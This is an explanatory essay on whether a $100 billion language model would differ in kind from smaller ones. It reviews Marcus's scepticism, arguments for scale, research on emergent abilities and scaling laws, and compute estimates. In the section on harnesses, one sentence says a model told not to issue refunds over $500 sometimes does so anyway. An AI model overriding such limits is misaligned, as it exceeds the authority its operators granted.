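# Would a $100 Billion Language Model Be a Different Kind of System?

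## The claim that a $100 billion language model is still a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. ChatGPT and its competitors run on LLMs, which developers have improved largely by making them bigger and training them longer, on more text and with more computing hardware. Researchers have long disputed how far this method can go. Some expect that enough scale will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work about as well as people do. Others expect a more expensive model with the same weaknesses. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a persistent critic of the industry, stated the sceptical position in March 2024: "A $100B LLM is still an LLM."

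He was reacting to a news story. On 29 March 2024 Anissa Gardizy and Amir Efrati reported in The Information, a technology news site, that executives at Microsoft and OpenAI were drawing up plans for a data center with a supercomputer of millions of specialised chips. Their sources were three people who had taken part in private conversations about it. In Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project* (2024), the news agency relayed the main figures: a cost of up to $100 billion, which Microsoft would probably finance and which was about a hundred times that of some of the biggest existing data centers, and a launch in 2028 for the supercomputer, named "Stargate". OpenAI did not immediately respond to the agency's questions, so this was an unconfirmed plan. (The Stargate joint venture that OpenAI later formed with Oracle and SoftBank is a different project.)

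Marcus replied the same day in *The Second Worst $100B Investment in The History of AI?* (2024) with what he called two guesses. The first was that a giant LLM might work much of the time but fail on unexpected cases, like driverless cars. He considered those the worst investment in the history of AI, since they had absorbed more than $100 billion and then run into an endless supply of odd cases. The second was that customers would not pay enough for the improvement to cover the cost, a doubt he still held in *The great Generative AI unraveling* in November 2026.

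His wording is more careful than the slogan. He writes that LLMs "may well" follow the pattern of driverless cars and that their reasoning and planning in unexpected scenarios are "likely" to be flawed. He leaves room for a $100 billion model that works noticeably better than a $1 billion one. Only the slogan is unhedged, and read literally it is indisputable, since spending more on a thing does not change what it is. His substantive claims are forecasts about a machine that did not exist, based on an analogy and on experience with smaller models. A proof would require a reason why no model of this type could avoid these failures at any size, and he gives none in the post.

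Marcus also thought two beliefs were driving the project: that $100 billion would buy AGI, and that customers would pay anything for it. He doubted both, and he thought that if they were wrong, the project would even delay AGI by drawing talented people away from other approaches.

### How developers train a language model

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The kettle", for example, the probability might be 25% for "boiled" and a small fraction of 1% for "sang". To produce everything a chatbot writes, a program repeatedly picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

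The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. A large model has billions of them, and they start out random. In pretraining, the first, general stage of training, the developer runs the network over trillions of tokens of text. At each token, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that comes next and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The network learns whatever grammar and geography it does because they help with prediction, not because anyone programs them in. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

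Developers track pretraining by the loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Take the sentence "The kettle boiled dry", count each word as one token, and suppose that two models give these invented probabilities:

| Actual next token | Model A: probability *p* | −ln *p* | Model B: probability *p* | −ln *p* |
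| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| kettle | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| boiled | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| dry | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | **2.65** | | **1.96** |

Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is about 14 for model A and 7 for model B. On average, model A's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tokens. The same numbers also measure compression, because an efficient code can store a token of probability *p* in −log₂ *p* bits. This sentence would take one bit less per token with model B's predictions than with model A's. That is why some researchers describe an LLM as a compressor. In practice, they compute the loss on held-out text, which was not used in training, so that memorised passages do not lower it.

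The loss is an average, which matters a good deal for Marcus's argument. Suppose a kind of token turns up once in a million tokens, and a model gives it a probability of 0.001 where a well-informed predictor would give 0.5. The mistake adds about 6.2 to the loss on that token but only about 0.000006 to the average. A model can therefore have a very low loss and still be very bad at many rare things.

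Post-training covers everything developers do to the base model afterwards. They train it on examples of instructions and good responses, and they use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, explains that the Chinese company DeepSeek made its model R1 by giving an existing model, V3, many hard problems and training it to do more of whatever it had done when it got the answer right.

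Models with this kind of training usually write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This helps because the network performs a limited number of computation steps for each token, so a problem that needs more steps can't be solved in a single token but may be solvable over a few thousand. Developers still combine the two stages. Microsoft AI (2026) describes pretraining its model MAI-Thinking-1 with "a simple scaling approach" and then applying RL designed for log-linear gains over many thousands of training steps. Log-linear means that each doubling of the training adds roughly the same amount to the score, so equal gains require more and more training.

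A finished model can still only emit tokens. To make it book a flight or repair a program, developers put it inside a harness, ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A columnist in Infobae, an Argentine news site, compared the model in November 2026 to an expert locked in a room who can only pass notes under the door. The harness is the program on the other side that picks up each note and carries out the request. The harness can also enforce rules. A model whose prompt forbids refunds over $500 will sometimes issue one anyway, but it can't if the payment program rejects larger sums.

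### The argument in four premises

Marcus's post is short and he does not set his reasoning out in steps, so a reader has to assemble the argument from it and from his other writing. It needs something like these four premises:

1. The money buys more of the same training: a larger network, more text and more computation, with the same objective.
2. Systems that come out of this training fail on rare and unexpected cases.
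3. Scale makes these failures fewer but does not remove them.
4. A system that keeps them is not different in kind from its smaller predecessors.

Premise 2, the failure on unexpected cases, has support beyond the driverless cars. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) repeats an argument Marcus first published in March 2022, that scale improves the prediction of words, which is not the same as comprehension. He added that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, data and computation, are observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably did. The arithmetic of averages above supports his argument, since loss can fall even if a model hasn't learned rare things. But the argument only establishes that prediction could improve without comprehension, and whether this happens in a given model has to be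 measured.

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has a separate objection about the data. In 2022 he argued that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so a model trained on text would never learn this, however powerful it was. GPT-4 could answer a question about this example, but one example does not show how much about the physical world is missing from text.

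To support premise 3, that scale leaves some of the failures in place, Marcus cited Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk said it had 15 times the compute of Grok 2. Grok 3 confidently told Marcus about a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Billings, Montana, that never happened, and it could not correctly label the basic parts of a bicycle. The fifteenfold increase therefore did not eliminate such errors, but we can't tell how fast they were declining, because Marcus did not put the same questions to Grok 2 and count the errors. The examples also date from February 2025, several generations of models ago.

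Premise 3 is nearly impossible to refute if "remove" means reducing the failure rate to zero, a standard people don't meet either. The version worth testing is that the system will still fail too often in situations its training did not cover for anyone to rely on it safely there. This is also closer to what Marcus wrote, since he expected large models to be "often" troubled by the unexpected.

Marcus himself no longer accepts the claim in premise 1 that companies only enlarge their models. In an interview that the columnist in Infobae discusses, he says that since late 2023 companies have been surrounding their models with conventional programming. Premise 4 sets a standard for what should count as a difference in kind, and Marcus does not defend it. Someone could grant that a larger model still makes the old mistakes but argue that its new abilities make it a different kind of system.

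Others share Marcus's doubts about AGI. According to the same column, 76% of 475 respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. This is some evidence of what experts expect from scaling, but the respondents could hold that view for reasons unrelated to rare cases.

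### The case for scale

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has defended the opposite view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He summarised it in *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He holds that clever new methods don't matter very much and that only about seven things do: the amount of raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that developers can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the calculation numerically stable. Next-token prediction and RL are both objectives of this sort, so Amodei would accept premise 1 only in a broad sense, in which "the same training" includes RL. He reports that Anthropic sees the same log-linear gains from RL, across a wide range of tasks, as it saw from pretraining.

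Amodei responds to the worry about unexpected cases by arguing that generalisation comes from breadth. GPT-1, OpenAI's first model in the series, learned from a narrow body of literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a linear regression on numbers it had never seen, though he says it did "not great". He expects RL to follow the same path, from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. If he is right, unexpected cases are not a fixed limit on LLMs, because broader training lets them handle more of those cases.

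Patel pointed out to Amodei that there is no publicly known scaling law for RL, and that companies are paying for special training environments that teach models to use Slack or a web browser. He asked why they would bother if models could learn such things on the job. Amodei answered that the environments are meant to provide variety, not to cover every skill. He conceded it is a puzzle why models need trillions of tokens when people learn from far fewer words. He put 90% on what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His remaining doubt was partly about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, and this is close to where Marcus expected trouble.

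Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, contradicted Marcus's post most directly in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published about ten weeks later, in June 2024. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he mentions the same rumoured Microsoft and OpenAI project and judges it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less will be enough for AGI.

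He gives his reasoning in another essay of the series, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, which counts progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computation used for the largest models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computation, had been adding roughly as much again. Between 2019 and 2023, this took the field from GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compares to a smart high-school student. He expected another increase of about 100,000-fold in the four years to the end of 2027, and with it another jump in ability of the same size.

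His best evidence is a failed forecast about the limits of larger models. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" introduced a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions in 2021, when the best models solved about 5% of them. The paper said that simply enlarging models would be impractical for strong mathematical reasoning, and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. The best score reached 50% by the middle of 2022 and was over 90% by 2024. This ought to make anyone cautious about declaring a limit. It is weaker evidence about premise 2, because competition problems follow well-known types, and Marcus is concerned with situations that nobody thought to put in a test.

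Aschenbrenner's forecast also relies on more than size. Part of it comes from what he calls "unhobbling", which means getting more out of a base model through RL from human feedback, chain of thought, tools and other methods. He also admits that suitable text was running out. Meta's Llama 3 had already trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which he estimated was close to everything usable on the public internet. He thought progress would level off without a new source of data or a more efficient way to learn.

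Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, stated this view in its purest form in November 2026. He wrote that most of the techniques in modern AI, though they may look separate, harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. In his account, prompting, fine-tuning and RL then draw out abilities that the predictor already has. He credits GPT-2 with coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 with picking up a task from a few examples, GPT-3.5 with fluent conversation, and GPT-4 with using chain of thought well. He says nobody could predict which ability would appear at which loss. He published the losses of OpenAI's models alongside this argument. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that these losses have been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

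Pachocki thus accepts premise 1 almost as Marcus would have put it in 2024. He agrees that the newest model is still a predictor and that more money makes it a better one, but he rejects the inference from "same process" to "same limits". So the two men do not really disagree about whether a $100 billion LLM is an LLM. Pachocki cites abilities that earlier models lacked, while Marcus cites errors that later models still make. One model can show both, so neither set of examples refutes the other.

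One caveat from OpenAI's chief scientist counts against his own thesis. Chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do without changing its loss, so the measure he proposes for general intelligence does not reflect at least one large improvement. He would answer that chain of thought only drew out something latent in GPT-4. That may be true, but it is hard to test, because any ability can be called latent after it has appeared.

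Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who wrote his essay a week before he joined Anthropic, considered which side has the burden of proof. Physics explains why neither a taller tower nor a hot air balloon will reach the moon, but no comparable law is known for LLMs. People have only predicted limits that they were sure the models would not pass. Carlini had made some of these predictions himself, and around 2021 he thought that next-token prediction could not yield more than a few coherent paragraphs. In 2025 he still believed that something fundamental would get in the way of exponential growth, and he cited GPT-4.5, which was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark. But he admitted that he had no idea what the obstacle would be. He asked anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to commit in advance to a specific one that would change their mind if models passed it.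 Marcus's post of March 2024 contains no such limit, neither a task nor an error rate that would have led him to call a $100 billion model something other than an LLM.

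## What would make a larger model a different kind of system

Premise 4 holds that a system which keeps failing on unexpected cases is not different in kind from its smaller predecessors. Whether that is right depends on what "different in kind" means, and people in this dispute use the phrase in at least four ways:

- A different design: the larger model has another architecture or another training objective.
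- New abilities: it does things that smaller models of the same design can't do at all.
- Reliability: it fails so rarely that people stop checking its work.
- General competence: it can do most intellectual work, as an AGI would.

"A $100B LLM is still an LLM" is trivially true as a statement about design, setting aside what to call a model once developers have connected it to tools. It doesn't settle whether a larger model would differ in abilities, reliability or general competence, which concern what a system does. These can also change separately. For example, a pocket calculator is so reliable that nobody checks its answers, though it has no general competence, while a trainee accountant has general competence but still has all their work checked.

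A user can estimate how reliable, in this sense, a model must be before they can stop checking its work. Suppose checking a piece of work takes 5 minutes and always catches an error, while a missed error takes 10 hours to fix. Checking then saves time on average if the failure rate is above 5/600, or about 0.8%. This user still has reason to check everything if the model improves from 3% failures to 1%, but can stop if it improves from 1% to 0.5%. If a missed error takes only 20 minutes to fix, the threshold rises to 25%. The user also has to know the failure rate for their own kind of case, which is hard to measure when such cases are rare.

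### From the same design to the same behaviour

The fact that a larger model has the same design as a smaller one is not enough to show that it will behave the same way. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) made a similar point about physics. He accepted that everything obeys a few simple fundamental laws, but argued that being able to reduce everything to those laws does not mean we can start from them and reconstruct the universe. For example, a single water molecule is neither liquid nor solid. Only a great many molecules together can freeze, though each still obeys the same laws.

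Similarly, we cannot tell what a very large network will do from the fact that it predicts the next token. This is a good objection to the slogan if someone offers it as an argument, but it is not evidence that a larger model would be a different kind of system. Anderson argues against inferring the same behaviour from the same parts, without giving a reason to expect different behaviour in any particular case, and a larger collection of the same parts often behaves like a smaller one.

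A next-word predictor can grow much larger without becoming a different kind of system. An n-gram model, a classical kind of language model, predicts a word by counting which words followed the preceding few words in a body of text. *Infini-gram* (2024) scaled this method up to a trillion tokens and removed the limit on how many preceding words the model can match. The resulting model is useful for analysing text written by people and by machines, and it can improve the predictions of neural models. But it is still a lookup table, though a very good one, and it can't hold a conversation. Size didn't help more because the method only has counts of what followed strings that occur in its text, so adding text only gives it more and longer matches.

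A sceptic about LLMs would need a reason that holds at every size. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim to have several, in the form of proofs. One proof lists all possible models and all possible inputs, then defines the correct answer to the first input as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second input as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once, however large it is.

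Another proof uses a question that people do ask, whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for every program. Suppose a model were wrong about only finitely many programs. Someone could then put the correct answers for those programs in a table and check the table before using the model. Together, the table and the model would be the algorithm that Turing proved impossible, so every model is wrong about infinitely many programs.

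These arguments rule out perfection for every computable system, including whatever might replace LLMs. They don't establish how often failures occur. A model that was wrong only about programs longer than a billion lines would be wrong about infinitely many programs, but few users would notice. The paper's closest result to Marcus's worry concerns arbitrary facts, such as specific dates. No pattern connects them, so a model has to memorise each one, and the number of training examples it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. This makes rare facts hard to cover, but it doesn't show that a model must handle unfamiliar situations badly, because situations usually have something in common with one another.

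### Emergent abilities

No known law settles the question, so researchers have looked at what happened when models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) applied the idea of emergence from Anderson's essay to scale. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They say this means nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

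They gathered published test scores for several families of models and plotted them against training compute, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. In most of these tests, the prompt gave the model a few worked examples and then a new question. Scores typically stayed at the level of guessing over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose steeply. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models of about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, and models of 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. Similarly, chain of thought only became better than asking for the answer directly on mathematical word problems at about 10²³ FLOP.

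The case most relevant to Marcus is the Word in Context test, in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With a single worked example in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the next-token objective was responsible, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same one-directional design as GPT-3. The PaLM model trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP also failed, but the one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ scored well above chance. So people who knew GPT-3 well had suspected its design for a failure that went away with scale. One test can't show that scale will fix other failures, and Wei and colleagues list dozens of tasks on which even the largest models of 2022 did no better than chance.

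The thresholds are not fixed. Wei and colleagues expect better data to lower them, and report that a different architecture has already lowered one. In one study, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones. Another group soon got the same behaviour from smaller models with a different architecture. An estimate that an ability needs 10²³ FLOP therefore applies to one way of training a model.

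### The objection from all-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. Suppose a correct answer is *L* tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. If the answer only counts when every token is right, the model's score is about *p* to the power *L*. For an answer of ten tokens:

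| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as the model improves. But someone who saw only the scores for whole answers would conclude that the ability appeared rather suddenly, somewhere between 80% and 95% accuracy per token. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model that gets half its tokens right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero, and the researchers would record it as unable to do the task.

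Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they scored whole answers, the larger models' ability seemed to appear abruptly. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the correct answer, the models improved smoothly with size. Using many more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model was slightly better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

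For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues relied on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's most probable option is the right one. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice questions disappeared when they scored the probability it gave to each option instead. They also deliberately produced jumps in small networks that reconstruct images. These networks improve smoothly with size, but they seem to acquire the ability suddenly if one counts only the images whose reconstruction error is below some cutoff.

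In an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, Schaeffer said there was no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts". The paper is more cautious. It acknowledges that errors on successive tokens are not independent, and states explicitly that LLMs may still have emergent abilities, since it explains only some of the claimed ones. Wei and colleagues had already noticed the problem with exact-match scoring. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' loss on the correct answer was improving while their scores were still close to chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because it does not predict when the score will start to rise.

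Another objection to partial credit is that users need the whole answer to be right. The sum of 4,237 and 5,512 is 9,749. A model that answers 1,749 gets three of the four digits right, but it is off by 8,000, which would be a serious error on an invoice. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same point with a task in which models unscramble the letters of a word. Counting token edits also gave a smooth curve on this task, but the curve tracked exact matches poorly, and an exact match is what "people are probably ultimately interested in". Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences.

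A change of kind does not have to be sudden or unpredictable, though most of this debate is about whether new abilities are. Physicists can predict exactly when water will freeze, but ice is still different from water. If one model gets 0.1% of whole answers right and a larger one gets 90%, the larger model can do something its predecessor could not do in practice, even if the improvement was smooth. The objection from scoring is therefore a weak argument against new abilities, but a good one against mysterious jumps, since someone who had measured accuracy per token could have predicted the ability.

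Later work also casts doubt on whether scoring explains all the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at many points during training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. It used accuracy and two continuous measures, including one that had removed the jumps in LaMDA. Scores on all three stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. So a continuous measure removes the jumps on some tasks but not others.

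Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a different reason for sudden jumps. Researchers usually train one model at each size, but the result also depends on the random seed, a number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some networks mostly succeeded, others mostly failed, and few fell in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the networks grew. A researcher who trained only one network at each size would see a sudden jump at the first size where the network happened to succeed.

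The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. This suggests that scoring doesn't create all the jumps. The experiment also counts against the idea that an ability switches on at one particular size. Networks with a single layer always failed, however wide they were, so there was a real minimum, but most networks only began to succeed well above it. The researchers saw something similar in the Qwen2.5 family of language models. They reset part of a half-billion-parameter model 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture that was one-tenth MMLU questions. Some copies never learned to answer in the required format, while others did at least as well as guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the copies did about as well as guessing or better.

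These were small models, because nobody can afford hundreds of large training runs. If the finding holds at larger sizes, it matters for a $100 billion model, which its developer would train only once. Abilities well within the model's reach would appear whatever the random seed. But if an ability at the edge of its reach did not appear, we could not tell from one run whether the scale was insufficient or the seed was unlucky.

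### Predicting task scores from loss

An obvious way to predict a larger model's abilities is to predict its loss, which follows regular laws as models grow, and then convert that loss into scores on particular tasks. The conversion is unreliable, so the abilities could still surprise researchers.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate. Results also depended on details of the set-up. On the CommonsenseQA test, scores went up and down in one study and improved cleanly in another, although both had trained models on some of the same text. In one comparison, the ranking of the training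 texts reversed when the researchers measured loss on a different held-out text.

Scale may help on more than 39% of tasks, because a noisy trend can still go upwards, and a test can appear to have no trend because the models were too similar. This happened with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where a trend became visible once the models covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, and they say that better methods may make prediction more reliable.

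Some evidence suggests that methods matter this much. In a later paper, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and other co-authors trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied their hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far each update moves the parameters. They found an accurate scaling law for the loss when they tried 256 combinations of settings at each size, but could see none when they tried only 4. They argue that these tuning problems also affect predictions of task scores, which have further problems of their own, so poor tuning may explain some of the irregular results of 2025.

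Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, make the strongest case that task scores are predictable. Working at Apple, they ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and skipped the loss altogether. They related the accuracy *Q* on each of twelve tests directly to the training compute *C*:

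−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

Here *A* and α are constants that they fitted separately for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. They were least accurate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where they were off by 5.6 points.

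Their formula also implies that failures would keep getting rarer as compute grows but never reach zero. When *Q* is close to 1, −log *Q* is almost equal to the failure rate, so the failure rate falls as a power of the compute. If α were 0.5, for example, a hundred times the compute would cut failures by a factor of ten. But the researchers deliberately left a lower limit on failures out of the formula, so it can't be evidence that no such limit exists.

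This result doesn't settle whether a far larger model would have new abilities, for two reasons. First, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 percentage points better than guessing, because lower scores were too variable. Their method can predict how fast an established ability will improve, but not when a model that is still guessing will start to do better. Second, a factor of 6.7 is small compared with the factor of 100 between a $1 billion and a $100 billion model. Longer forecasts have sometimes worked. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models with as little as a thousandth of the compute, although larger models did not do steadily better on some individual problems.

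Part of the difficulty is that the loss is an average. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how a language model's scores would change over the rest of its training. They gave the network the model's earlier scores and its predictions on 256,000 individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. The usual formula, which converts average loss into a score, had an average error of 3.56 points, even though they gave it the true future loss.

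Hu and colleagues also trained one version of the network on average probabilities instead of individual ones, and another on earlier scores alone. The version trained on scores alone did better than the one trained on averages on eight of the ten tests they list separately, so for predicting a particular ability, the average was often worse than no information about the loss. They trained their predictor on models with at most a billion parameters and tested it on models with up to 12 billion, so nobody knows whether it would work at the scale Marcus was writing about.

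Researchers disagree about whether two models with the same loss have the same abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* assumes that they do if they learned from the same data, even when nobody can predict those abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks. Both can be right if loss predicts abilities well only among models trained in the same way. But even if models with the same loss always had the same abilities, researchers could use loss to predict a new model's abilities only if they had already seen a model with that loss. OpenAI has matched abilities to its own models' losses only after the fact.

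### What would count as evidence

Each sense of "different in kind" needs its own observations:

| Sense | For a change of kind | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different design | Developers replace the architecture or the next-token objective | The larger model keeps both, as an LLM does by definition |
| New abilities | On tasks chosen in advance, smaller models with the same training recipe give almost no correct answers beyond guessing, and the larger one gives many | The larger model improves only where smaller ones already had some success |
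| Reliability | On cases sampled from real use, including rare ones, failures fall below the rate at which checking pays | The failure rate levels off above that rate, or falls only for common cases |
| General competence | The model matches competent people across most occupations, on work nobody prepared it for | Some ordinary kinds of work stay beyond it while people keep doing them |

Attributing a new ability to scale requires comparing models that differ only in scale, and commercial models almost never allow this. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can change task scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. One of the limits Carlini suggests a sceptic might commit to is that a model can't produce anything more intelligent than its training data. He considers this partly refuted, because models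 trained on chess games between weak players have played better than any of those games. This result counts against a fixed limit on LLMs, but it isn't evidence about scale, because it didn't require a larger model.

People also stop checking when they are busy or when a system sounds confident, so their stopping is little evidence of reliability unless someone has measured the failure rate. Measuring that rate takes many cases. If a model makes no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, by the usual 95% standard, which is too high for the user who can only stop checking below 0.8%. And if one case in a thousand is of some unusual kind, a sample of 300 will probably not contain any, so it can't show how the model handles them.

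## What $100 billion buys

Marcus took the rumoured project to be "a $100B LLM plus infrastructure", which leaves open how much of the money would go into one model. Large sums in news about AI can refer to at least three different things:

- The capital cost of a site, which is what a company pays for the land, buildings, power equipment and chips of a data center. The site then works for years, on many models.
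- The cost of a training run, which is what it costs to occupy some of those chips for the months it takes to train one model.
- A company's compute commitments, which are its promises to pay suppliers for computing over many years, both to train models and to run them for customers.

The Stargate rumour was about the capital cost of a site. A $100 billion site commits much less money to one model than a $100 billion training run would, because a run uses the site for only a few months of its life. The cost of a run also excludes the experiments that precede it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and training, puts OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. That spending rose even though the final run for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, probably used less computation than the run for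 GPT-4.5 before it.

### From dollars to computation

Builders measure data centers by electrical power. Epoch AI estimates that data centers typically cost $44 billion per gigawatt of server power to build and equip, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that price, $100 billion buys about 2.3 gigawatts.

OpenAI trained its newest models on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 graphics processing units (GPUs) that draws about 140 kilowatts, according to Infobae. One gigawatt of server power can therefore run about 514,000 GPUs, and 2.3 gigawatts can run about 1.17 million. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), from the brokerage Bernstein, estimates that a rack and its share of the building cost $5.9 million. At that price, $100 billion would buy about 1.22 million GPUs, which is close to the estimate based on power.

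At its peak, each of these GPUs can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but in practice it spends much of its time waiting for data. In a 2024 analysis of how far training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs for 72 days. The run took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, 40% of the roughly 10²⁶ those GPUs could have done at full speed. According to leaked figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 still older GPUs for 90 to 100 days, which works out to about 30% of full speed.

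Suppose the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total is then:

1.17 × 10⁶ GPUs × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this is about 500 times as much. The result depends on the inputs:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $60 billion per gigawatt | $44 billion per gigawatt | $5.9 million per rack |
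| GPUs for $100 billion | 0.56 million | 1.17 million | 1.22 million |
| Share of peak speed | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 100 days | 270 days |
| Precision | 16-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| **Training compute (FLOP)** | **3 × 10²⁷** | **1 × 10²⁸** | **6 × 10²⁸** |
| **Multiple of GPT-4** | **160** | **500** | **2,800** |

The low column uses the top of Nvidia's price range of $50 to 60 billion, which Bernstein thinks anticipates more expensive future hardware. It also counts cooling and other overheads in the gigawatt, as Infobae does when it puts 400,000 GPUs at 1.2 gigawatts. The high column differs from the middle one mainly because the run lasts nine months and uses 8-bit numbers, which the GPUs process about twice as fast. So a developer's choices about the run matter as much as the price of the site.

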